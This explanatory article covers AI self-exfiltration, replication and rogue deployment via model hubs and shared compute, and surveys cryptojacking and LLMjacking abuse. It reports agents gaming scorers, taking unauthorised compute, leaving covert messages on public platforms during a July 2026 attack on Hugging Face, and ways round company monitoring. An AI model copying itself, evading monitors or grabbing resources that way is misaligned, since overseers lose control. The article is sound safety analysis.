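# AI Self-Exfiltration Through Open Model Hubs and Shared Compute Platforms

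## What would it mean for an AI to copy itself onto a public platform?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as running commands, editing files and calling other services over the internet. Some services that agents use in ordinary work also offer storage or processing power to the public. In principle, an agent could put a copy of itself on such a service, or use one to keep running after the people responsible for it wanted it stopped. Researchers have tested parts of this ability since 2023. The notes to *The perilous state of frontier AI* record that in July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs the largest public website for sharing AI models, disclosed a security incident involving an agent.

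"Copy itself" can mean anything from saving a page of notes to a website, which is trivial, to getting a trillion-parameter model to run on somebody else's hardware, which is far harder.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a trained model, which is a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, but another program has to load the file, feed it text and act on the text that comes out. The harness is the ordinary software that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, instructions and memory. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) places the harness between the model and its environment, with the weights outside it, but notes that the boundary is not always sharp.

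An agent works in a loop. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a prompt with the goal and any relevant notes. The model generates a next action, the harness carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. The model retains nothing between calls, and *Phronix* (2026) explains that continuity comes from what the harness puts back into the prompt. An agent's memory is therefore stored text, separate from the weights and usually far smaller. Most agents also hold credentials, the passwords and access keys that let them log in to other services. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosting service that runs the harness in one place and the agent's code in another, away from the credentials. A log of every model call and result connects the two, and engineers can reconstruct a whole run from it.

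Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, treat an agent as replicated when its prompts, weights and harness have been copied elsewhere. By that standard, a copy with an empty memory and no passwords is still a replica, much like the original at the start of its first run. A copy that also had the memory could continue the original's unfinished work. Credentials hardly seem to be part of the agent's identity, since they determine what a copy can reach and their owner can cancel them.

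Other researchers have defined self-copying differently. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early study from the testing organisation METR, included the task of writing a new agent that called OpenAI's models over the internet. Such an agent may behave just like the one that made it, even though no weights have been copied. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) sets a stricter test, requiring the AI system itself to end up running on the target machine.

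A person or an agent could also attach a harness to a different model. A harness can contain corrections for a particular model's habits, and these become outdated when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers added a correction to the harness. A transplanted harness would carry over the goal and the notes, but not the original model's abilities or trained behaviour, which are in the weights. Whether the result is "the same agent" is partly a matter of definition, but the original agent's goal may survive in a text file even if the model that pursued it does not.

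### Open and closed weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model's output. An agent built on a closed model usually has its harness on the user's machine. When the harness needs the model, it sends a prompt to the developer's servers and receives text back, while the weights stay on those servers. The agent may be able to copy its harness, instructions and memory elsewhere, but the copy still has to call the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse those calls.

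Air and colleagues ran into this limit in their tests. Claude and GPT agents could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, to install instead. This produced a working agent on a new machine, though arguably not a copy of the agent that installed it.

The exception is an agent that works inside the company that built it. Developers use their own models for AI research, and some of that work happens on machines that hold the weights. Redwood Research's June 2024 essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* points out that a model with this kind of access could start an unmonitored copy of itself using the computing power already available. Moving the weights off the company's network would be harder to hide because the file is large. The developer can also set an egress limit, which restricts how much data may leave a network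 or where it may go.

### What the platforms lend

A model hub is a public website where users store and share models, datasets and small applications. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. A hub mainly provides storage and an address from which others can download the files. Users keep models in repositories, which are folders that record every change, or in "buckets" for files that change often. According to *Storage limits*, Hugging Face offers free space for public repositories on a best-effort basis, asks that large uploads be useful to others, and charges for private storage above a free tier.

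A hosted inference endpoint only lets customers use a model. The provider runs the model on its own machines (running a trained model is called "inference") and returns answers over the internet. Customers choose from the models on offer and don't need the weights. All of METR's 2023 test agents worked this way, with a small program on one machine calling GPT-4 or Claude on another.

Renting compute is much closer to borrowing a whole computer. Lambda, for instance, rents out servers with eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and lets customers choose the software. Free services tend to be more limited. Hugging Face lends GPUs to demo apps on its site only while the apps are using them, and charged $1 per ten minutes of use beyond the quota (Hugging Face, 2026).

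Volunteer GPU networks pool hardware owned by private individuals. AI Horde has operated since 2022 and, according to its *Our Mission* page, has answered more than 250 million text requests on donated machines. It does not verify users' identities, a check often called know-your-customer (KYC). Anyone may use it free and anonymously, and those who contribute computing power get priority. In Petals, another such network, members each load a small part of a model and produce the answer together.

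To a user, Petals and AI Horde look more like hosted endpoints than rented servers, and they mostly don't offer unattended computers where a program could install itself. Hosting part of a model on Petals does not let other people run their own code on the host's machine. AI Horde's users likewise receive images and text, and the volunteer organisation Haidra runs the central infrastructure that the service depends on.

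Shared compute platforms lend or rent processing power to many users through free tiers, GPU marketplaces or volunteer networks. One site can be both a model hub and a shared compute platform. Hugging Face stores files, passes requests to hosted models, hosts small apps and runs computing jobs for a fee, so a report that an agent "used Hugging Face" could refer to any of these services.

### Storing a copy, running a copy, leaving things behind

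An agent could use a platform to store a copy of its weights and harness. The stored copy makes no decisions, needs no GPU, and is harmless until someone or something loads it. It can remain on the platform for as long as the host keeps the file. Storing a copy adds very little for an open-weight model, since the weights are usually on a hub already. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the full weights were on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

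Running a copy, rather than just storing it, requires hardware with enough memory for as long as the copy is to keep working, and somebody has to supply or pay for that hardware. An agent could instead run only its harness on a small machine and get its answers from a hosted endpoint. The agent would need far less computing power of its own, but the copy would depend on a provider who can close the account.

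The least demanding use is to leave behind files or accounts that a later run can pick up. A model retains nothing between calls, but a later run that finds an earlier run's notes and a working login can continue the same project after the first has ended. "Staging" means using an outside account or repository in this way, as a temporary store for files, results or instructions. Storing an agent's files on a hub is ordinary. Hugging Face invites users to upload the session records of their coding agents, and its *Changelog* (2026) recommends its buckets for agents' own storage. So an agent's files on a hub are not in themselves evidence that anything has gone wrong. That depends on whether the people responsible for the agent knew about the files and had allowed them.

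### How large a copy is

Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* computes the size of the weights in bytes by multiplying the number of parameters by the bits per weight and dividing by eight. Parameters are the individual learned numbers, and bits per weight is how many bits the file uses to store each one.

A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 54 GB (27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes). It fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, and Air and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on one such GPU. Running a model uses some of the remaining 26 GB as working space, including a cache that grows with the length of the text the model is handling. For a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, Raschka puts the cache at about 4.8 GB for a text of some 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

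A trillion parameters at 8 bits take up about 1 TB, more than ten times what an 80 GB GPU can hold. Many models of this size use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, about 32 billion in Moonshot's Kimi K2. This reduces computation but not memory use, because all the weights have to stay loaded. vLLM is a widely used program for running models. Its deployment guide, *Kimi K2 Instruct*, gives 16 GPUs as the smallest set-up that handles long texts on a common type of server. Lambda runs the model on one server with eight newer GPUs.

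Storing a model's weights at lower precision shrinks the file. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* lists a later Kimi model at about 2 TB with 16 bits per weight and about 594 GB with 4. The 4-bit version fits comfortably on a server whose eight GPUs have 1,128 GB of memory in total. An 8-bit version would leave only about a ninth of that memory for anything besides the weights.

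The largest open models are too large to run on even these machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured the download at 1.56 TB, even though the model uses only about 4 bits per weight. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives the minimum hardware as eight NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. Storing such a model takes about one large hard disk, so it is much easier than running it. The difference is much smaller for a 27-billion-parameter model, but a model of that size is also much less capable than the best ones.

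### Self-exfiltration, replication, persistence and rogue deployment

Self-exfiltration is an AI moving its own weights, without permission, to a place its developer does not control. Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, set out the idea in a 2023 essay, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. In his account, an owner controls a model if they can take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. As a rule of thumb, that means the model runs on the owner's servers. He thought exfiltration was probably irreversible because copies are easy to make and hard to find. The concept applies mainly to closed models, since open ones are, in Leike's words, "already exfiltrated with their release". A closed model that uploaded its weights to an outside repository without permission would have exfiltrated itself even if nobody ever loaded and ran them.

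Autonomous replication means that an AI agent sets up further working copies of itself without human help. Copies of open-weight models count too. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent downloaded the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face onto the new machine instead of transferring them from the old one. For an agent running on Qwen, that would be replication without exfiltration, since the weights were never secret. METR's broader notion of "autonomous replication and adaptation" adds that the system can earn money, acquire computing power and change its approach when a plan fails. Kinniment and colleagues left the theft of weights out of their threshold because they wanted it to remain useful after a leak. Leike also separated replication from theft, but argued that replication skills matter little as long as a model is properly secured. His argument applies only to closed models,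 and even then it depends on how good the security is.

Persistence means that an agent, or what it has set up, stays active or recoverable after its run should have ended. One of METR's 2023 tasks was to write a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots. This moves no weights and creates no second copy, but rebooting the machine no longer stops the agent. Persistence can also happen on a larger scale and partly through neglect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes copies that an organisation believes it has decommissioned but that keep running and using resources with nobody overseeing them.

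A rogue deployment consists of AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for them, inside or outside the developer's systems. Redwood Research, which introduced the term, defined it by the absence of safety measures. That definition includes cases in which no AI exfiltrates itself, such as an employee skipping the monitoring out of laziness or a thief running stolen weights in his own data centre. An AI can also start a rogue deployment by running an unmonitored copy on its developer's own machines. Redwood Research considered this internal kind possibly the bigger problem, because simple measures might stop weights from leaving, but noted that the defender knows where the data centre is and can shut it down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied the term to agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded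 that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them.

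## Why do some researchers expect it, and why do others doubt it?

AI safety researchers first treated self-copying as a capability to measure. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) as a threshold to watch for, because they thought an AI that passed it would be much harder to limit. The agents they tested were far from reaching it. Some researchers now treat ARA as a forecast of how people might lose control of AI. Others think it was only ever a measure of capability, and that the real danger lies inside the companies where the models already run.

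### From yardstick to threat

Testers can give a single supervised agent a set of tasks and report which ones it fails. Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that these results are much less informative once an AI can spread outside human control, because testers would then need to know what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend their earnings on making more copies or on running faster. They could fine-tune themselves, which means training further on chosen examples, and possibly train more capable successors. Some might get better at designing biological weapons, but even ransomware and blackmail would do serious damage at that scale.

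METR's twelve test tasks were deliberately easier than ARA. An agent able to survive by itself in the real world should have managed most of them, so an agent that failed nearly all of them was probably not a threat of this kind. But an agent could pass every task and still be unable to survive on its own. The reassuring result also covered only the agents METR had built. Further training or a better harness might have made the same models more capable, and METR declined to extend its conclusion to the next generation of models.

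Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, turned the yardstick into a warning. He worked at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, and he wanted AI safety researchers to make a non-proliferation treaty one of their first demands. His argument, with METR's reasoning filled in, needs five things to be true:

1. The agent, or a person willing to launch it, can get hold of the weights.
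2. The agent can obtain hardware to run a copy on, by paying for it or by stealing it.
3. Each copy brings in at least as much as it costs to run, so that their number can grow.
4. People fail to remove all the copies.
5. The surviving copies do serious harm, either straight away or after they have become more capable.

Public platforms matter most for getting the weights and the hardware. Model hubs already distribute the weights of open models, and Segerie imagined an agent opening an account with a cloud provider, paying for a machine and installing itself there. The agent would have to get the money elsewhere, and METR's two examples were freelance work and cybercrime.

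His argument that people could not get rid of the copies depends much less on platforms. The weights of an open or leaked model would already be circulating through file-sharing networks. Copies could lie dormant on private computers, and individuals could download the model and start it again. He therefore thinks that restarting every machine at every cloud provider would not be enough, because a single surviving copy could spread again. If he is right, a hub would achieve little by deleting a runaway agent's files.

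But model weights do nothing while they sit in storage. The weights of many open models are already impossible to recall, and that alone has not produced a population of runaway agents. A set of running copies that pays for itself would be new, and Segerie admitted he was unsure about the early stages. He expected the first such agents to be "very dumb" and thought people could probably stop them if they caused enough disruption.

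Segerie's longer-term worry was natural selection. Copies that avoid deletion and gather resources leave more copies behind, so most of the population would eventually behave that way, whatever goal the first agent had. But selection needs variation, and exact copies of the same weights have the same tendencies, so the process would start only if copies retrained themselves or changed one another's instructions. Segerie assumed such changes, since he was writing about AIs with "full adaptation" that could hide and resist shutdown. He gave a 60% chance that such an AI would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control. He was assuming that the AI had already escaped and stayed free, so the 60% doesn't account for how likely that is. His timeline ranged from six months to five years, which would mean mid-2029 at the latest.

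### Could runaway copies pay their way?

A commenter on Segerie's essay doubted that AIs of roughly human ability would get far by self-exfiltrating. They would operate at the fringes of society and have to keep fending off people trying to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less computing power, and once they were spending large sums, they would also have to fool the police. The commenter accepted that superintelligent AIs could do all of this. Before then, though, people would be deploying millions of other models on sensitive work, including AI development. The commenter was much more worried that some of those might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

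The same commenter recalled that METR had introduced ARA mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers. The commenter also said that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, a co-author of METR's 2023 study, regretted how much people had come to treat ARA as a threat in its own right. Another commenter largely agreed but thought ARA was more useful than that, arguing that an AI that can't manage even ARA probably can't do much direct harm by itself, so the test gives a rough upper bound on the danger.

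Other readers replied that runaway copies might overcome their disadvantage in computing power by stealing more of it, or by stealing the laboratories' latest advances instead of trying to match them. But both would require great skill at hacking, and an AI that could break into the leading laboratories at will would be dangerous whether or not it ever copied itself.

If governments made the laboratories pause to slow AI down, rogue copies might carry on and overtake the laboratories. This could happen, but a government strong enough to hold back the largest AI companies could probably also restrict the supply of GPUs to everyone else.

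A more modest reply, which seems harder to dismiss, is that somebody might release an agent whose only goal is to make as many copies of itself as possible. Such an agent would not have to keep up with anyone as long as it covered its costs. That is much easier to achieve, but also less dangerous, at least at first. Segerie compared a population of such agents to an endemic virus. The agents would be a lasting and perhaps very expensive nuisance, but not a rival to the laboratories.

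Even covering costs may be difficult. Larger models need far more hardware, so the copies that are cheapest to spread are also the least capable. More copies also mean more payments and more traffic for somebody to notice. Another of Segerie's readers expected ordinary companies to be the first to use AI to sell services and set up more copies of itself, under human management. Competition would then push the price of those services down towards the cost of the computing power, leaving an independent agent no profit to run on. This argument holds for honest trade, but not for an agent that steals its computing power or lives off crime.

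Another fair objection is that human criminals are the more immediate threat. *AI is assisting cyberattacks*, from the AI Safety Newsletter, described reports from the summer of 2026 that hackers from Iran and China, some working for their governments, were using AI to launch far more attacks. The attackers, whose targets included critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain, did not need an AI that could survive on its own.

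The two threats overlap, however. A person who releases a self-copying agent for profit is a criminal using AI, and METR had such people in mind in 2023 when it designed its threshold to remain useful after a leak. The copies may still be running after the police arrest that person, so although the objection is persuasive about who is likely to cause harm first, it doesn't settle whether self-copying would make that harm harder to end.

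### Replication in the laboratories' safety policies

AI companies took an early interest in METR's measure. OpenAI discussed METR's tests of a pre-release GPT-4 in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. Anthropic adopted a version that, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, put more weight on attack skills. It assessed whether a model could make meaningful progress towards gathering resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving if nobody intervened to stop it.

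Replication has since become less prominent in both companies' policies. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* made ARA one of the company's new "research categories", along with long-range autonomy and "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test). These abilities could pose a risk of severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for the risks it formally tracks. The company said it was still working out threat models and tests for them.

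The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought this was a mistake. He argued that a company that will "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is bound to fail, especially when the threat is autonomous replication. He has a point, since the first serious case may well happen in a way nobody had described. But a company can hardly test a safeguard without some idea of what it is supposed to stop.

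OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers the issue under "loss of control", meaning situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers and calls most of this scheme exploratory. The closest match to ARA is an example in the top tier of a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to prevent it. Models in that tier are also better than the most expert humans at most complex projects. METR set its 2023 threshold far lower, so a model could be capable of ARA in METR's sense long before it reached OpenAI's top tier.

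The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none specifically for replication. The section on misaligned AI covers sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this risk to come mainly from AI systems used heavily inside major AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained and interfere with the evidence about their own safety.

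Anthropic has not dropped the outside scenario altogether. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which the company listed nine ways that sabotage by an AI could contribute to a catastrophe, including "Self-exfiltration and Autonomous Operation" and "Persistent Rogue Internal Deployment."

People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a written threshold. After an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several specialists said the models might have reached a risk category that called for much stronger action under OpenAI's own policy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*).

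### The case for looking inside the companies

An agent working at an AI company already has the resources that a runaway copy would have to find for itself. The company has loaded the weights onto suitable hardware and pays for the electricity, so the agent would not need an income or an account on an outside platform. It would need to start an unmonitored run and keep people from noticing it. It might also have help from dishonest employees or outside hackers, a possibility Redwood Research allowed for.

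METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was the first systematic attempt to find out how realistic this is. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

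80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes agents that could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for could, set up machines with it, and escape that person's casual notice. At Anthropic, this might have been enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. Exfiltrating the model's weights would have been harder, because both Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them.

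METR found that uneven abilities limited the agents. They could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. According to 80,000 Hours, he wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways of getting round the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were effective. Rein expected Anthropic to catch a deeply misaligned Claude within days, or weeks at most.

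This is good evidence about the spring of 2026 because METR had seen internal company systems that outside researchers normally can't see, and it gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. But the risk stayed down largely because the agents were clumsy, and every AI company is trying to make its agents better at planning. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

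Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the report, went further in August 2026. She had also helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, in which large numbers of OpenAI's agents had cooperated without permission. In an essay quoted by Platformer, she wrote that the July events felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company.

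Cotra's forecast covered only the first stage, and only what agents would be able to do, not whether they would do it, though some readers took it to mean a takeover in six months. She then sketched how the situation might get worse. The rogue agents could recruit newer and more capable models into their group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, until the group effectively controlled how the next models were built. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

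Cotra compared the July incident with the typical published case of an AI cheating on a task half a year earlier, in which a single agent tampered with a test or looked up the answers. In July more than a thousand agents took part, and they pursued projects that outlasted any one agent's run. She argued that another jump of the same size could give agents a reason to try very hard to stay hidden inside the company. This argument relies heavily on one striking incident. The July agents were also mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so their success is less informative about the skill that METR had found weakest in the spring. Cotra found this worrying because she thought that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators, and that the next group might not give such a clear warning.

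During the incident, the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, but some left messages for each other on public websites, including in datasets on Hugging Face. So a public platform can be useful to a group of agents even if no weights leave the company.

### Why would an agent do it?

An agent that could copy itself might have no reason to, and the early experiments could not show whether it had one. Kinniment and colleagues gave their simplest agent standing instructions that stated its ultimate goal as "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". When a model refused to carry out a step, a human overseer could replace the refusal with a more cooperative sentence and let it continue. These choices were reasonable in a study of what agents could do, but they mean the results provide almost no evidence of what an agent would do if left alone.

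Better evidence was available by 2026, and on the whole it supported the sceptics. METR collected incidents from the companies, published reports and its own tests, and compared how far the agents had overstepped their instructions and how hard they had tried to conceal it. Many had done both, sometimes flagrantly. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

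The usual reply is that an agent may look for outside resources just to finish its task, even if it has no goal of gaining power or surviving. 80,000 Hours gives an example from METR's report. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem with the help of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through an account it had been given. When the account ran out of credit, Claude noted that the task called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer would check only the final output, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead.

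Developers unintentionally encourage this kind of behaviour by rewarding models during training for appearing to solve a problem, which also rewards undetected cheating. On one programming task that METR had made very hard, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. Agents also usually work with limited computing power. 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment, since extra computing power makes it more likely to complete the task and win approval.

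This counters the claim that agents have no motive at all, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Segerie was worried about. Claude borrowed a free service to get one job done, made no copy of itself, and had no evident use for the service afterward. An agent with that motive might take computing power it had no right to, or leave files where a later run could find them, but it would have much less reason to spend years hiding from the police.

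Even if the original model had no motive to spread, a person could tell an agent to do so, or natural selection might eventually produce the motive if copies were already multiplying and changing. The first route requires someone to launch the agent, and the second requires a population of copies that has already survived long enough to evolve.

The July incident does not fit either side's view well. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about how their work would be scored, which is again the narrow, task-bound motive. But they also helped one another when doing so did not benefit their own tasks. Several volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early so that the others could learn from the results. That is hard to reconcile with an instinct for self-preservation, but it suggests that a group of agents can keep a shared project going after individual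 runs end.

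## How have people abused model hubs and free compute?

People were taking free or stolen computing power from online platforms well before AI agents could try it. Most wanted to mine cryptocurrency, resell access to AI models or spread malware. Their cases provide some evidence of how long unwanted use of a platform lasts and what ends it, which helps in assessing Segerie's assumption that people would fail to remove every runaway copy. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such abuse, and it leaves out abuse that nobody noticed.

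### Mining on free accounts

Miners earn cryptocurrency by running huge numbers of repetitive calculations. For some minor coins, the computing costs far more than the reward, so mining them is profitable only when somebody else pays. Build services have been one source of free computing. They lend programmers a small computer for as long as it takes to test each change to their software, and many give new users some of this time for free. Security researchers call making money from such offers "freejacking".

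*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes a large freejacking group that the security company Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN. The group had more than 30 accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy, two services for building and running apps. Sysdig found it when one of the company's automatic checks flagged a program with an odd name and suspicious behaviour on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software.

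The group used each of its GitHub repositories for only a day or two. Some then disappeared, and Sysdig could not tell whether GitHub had taken them down or the miners had deleted them after using up the free allowance of 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours) a month per account.

Sysdig estimated that the miners needed several thousand free accounts to earn $137, using computing that would have cost a paying customer about $103,000. Morin wondered whether the group was practising on obscure coins before moving on to valuable ones, or using the mining to distract from something else. Each free GitHub account cost the company only about $15 a month, which may help explain why the group could hold so many.

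Sysdig had seen only a small part of the operation. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a January 2023 report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the same group back to August 2019. Unit 42 examined more than 250 GB of the group's software and records and counted over 130,000 accounts, about 100,000 of them on Heroku. The group also used paid services, probably with false or stolen credit cards, and didn't pay the bills. The largest unpaid bill that Unit 42 mentions was $190, though it suspected that others were much larger.

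The group opened GitHub accounts fastest in November 2022, at three to five a minute. Sysdig had published its findings the month before, so publicity alone did not slow the group down. Unit 42 saw only some of the sign-ups, and its figures cover just three months, but a group that could replace accounts at that rate did not depend much on any one account. The group had lasted more than three years, even though each repository was typically useful for only a day or two.

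Providers had tightened their free trials in response to earlier freejackers. Some made it slower to open an account, for example by adding CAPTCHAs, and some asked for a valid credit card. PURPLEURCHIN still opened accounts in bulk. These measures also make free services less convenient for honest users, and Morin expected providers to raise prices to cover the cost of the abuse.

Free computing can also come through a channel that the provider is not watching closely. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, November 2023) reported that cryptocurrency miners were using Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, by signing up for free online courses that included access to it. Google bore the cost, although the miners got the offer through the education company Coursera.

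### Stolen access to hosted models

A thief needs only a customer's login or API key (the password a program uses to call a service) to use a large model on a hosted service, and the customer gets the bill. Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after it saw thieves use stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models. The thieves' software could check whether a stolen login worked on any of ten AI services, and Sysdig thought they meant to sell the access.

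Sysdig estimated that a thief using the model Claude 2 through a victim's Amazon cloud account could cost the victim $46,080 a day. This assumes the thief stays at Amazon's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in four regions all day, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, or $8 a minute per region. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the worst case at over $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus.

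Thieves made a few hundred requests a day for several months on the accounts that Sysdig was monitoring, then 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the content was role-play, much of it sexual. One user was apparently a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a project on chatbots and couldn't use the legal service because of sanctions. Most of this demand came from people who wanted to use a good model without paying or without following its provider's rules.

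By early 2025, resellers were selling access to AI models through proxies, relay servers that hold a stock of keys and forward customers' requests to the real provider. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) counted more than 20 proxies, including one that ran as an app on Hugging Face and had added DeepSeek-V3 within days of the model's release. Another sold 30 days of access for $30. Over four and a half days, its customers used more than two billion tokens, which Sysdig valued at almost $50,000. The proxy's counter reset at every restart, so the full cost was probably much higher. Some proxies used hundreds of keys, so they could keep running when a provider cancelled one.

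These businesses have grown since. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes a service that offered unlimited use of several recent Claude and GPT models below the market price. The sellers can read every prompt that passes through their servers, and may sell the prompts as training material for other models.

Actual charges have now reached Sysdig's worst case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. According to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and in one case thieves made over 500,000 calls to a model in less than eight hours. Several victims had never turned on the AI services they were paying for. One reseller sold unlimited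 use for about $60 a month, while a single company bore almost $1 million of the cost.

Smaller customers have lost money too. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a Reddit user's claim that a stolen Google key had cost them $82,314 in two days, when they normally spent $180 a month. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists losses of nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in AI credits at another and $25,000 for a software architect. Okta and Google each describe a loss of around $1 million, but these may be the same case, so they don't show how common such losses are.

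This kind of theft normally ends when someone notices it and the owner or provider cancels the key. Unit 42 pointed out in August 2026 that many AI providers don't limit how much an account can use, and send the bill only at the end of a cycle. The victim may therefore not find out until the thief has used an enormous number of tokens. Smith reports in *AI Token Jacking* that Unit 42 found stolen keys can be in use in a resale service within minutes.

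Providers have begun to look for the theft themselves. Google told The Hacker News that it had started to detect leaked keys and block them from its Gemini models. Okta reports that some AI companies now log affected users out automatically and remove their payment cards. The measures that Google's researchers recommend to customers include a spending cap, which would limit the loss even if no one spotted the thief.

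### Open model servers and hijacked clusters

Some organisations run open-weight models on their own servers and leave them open to the internet without a password. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the company Pillar Security set up decoy servers to observe attackers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reported 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. The attempts began within hours of a server appearing in public listings of internet-connected machines.

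Pillar traced part of this traffic to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below the normal price. The marketplace was still operating when Pillar published its findings on 28 January. Attempts on decoys show how actively people look for open servers, but not how many real ones they find or how long they keep access to them. Cohen and Fogel expected a login requirement to stop opportunists of this kind.

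Other thieves have taken over whole clusters, which are groups of computers that work together. Many AI companies use a program called Ray to divide a job among the machines in a cluster. Ray's developers intended it for closed networks, and by default it lets anyone who can connect to it run jobs. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers left open to the internet, and were mining cryptocurrency on them and stealing their data.

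By November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz had counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand (*ShadowRay 2.0*, 2025). This overstates the number of victims because some servers were researchers' decoys and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. But a new group was already mining cryptocurrency on real clusters and may have been doing so since September 2024. One of the clusters had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

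The miners also used captured clusters to look for others, so the operation spread partly by itself. Lumelsky and Elbaz found signs that the miners had written some of the code with a language model, but the operation could spread without AI making decisions, much as computer worms have for decades.

The miners kept their software on GitLab, another code-sharing site, and captured machines fetched updates from there. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025 after Oligo reported it, but five days later the miners were using GitHub instead. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had a new account there within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz suspected that the group had automated its recovery, and the campaign was still active when they published their report on 18 November.

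GitLab and GitHub seem to have acted reasonably quickly, but they could remove only the files on their own sites. A miner already running on a captured cluster keeps running after its update page is gone, so the cluster's owner has to remove it and close the network. Ray's developers did not change the underlying behaviour, which they regard as safe when people use Ray as intended, but they published advice and a tool for checking whether a cluster is open to the internet. More than 200,000 servers were still open, so many users had evidently not followed the advice.

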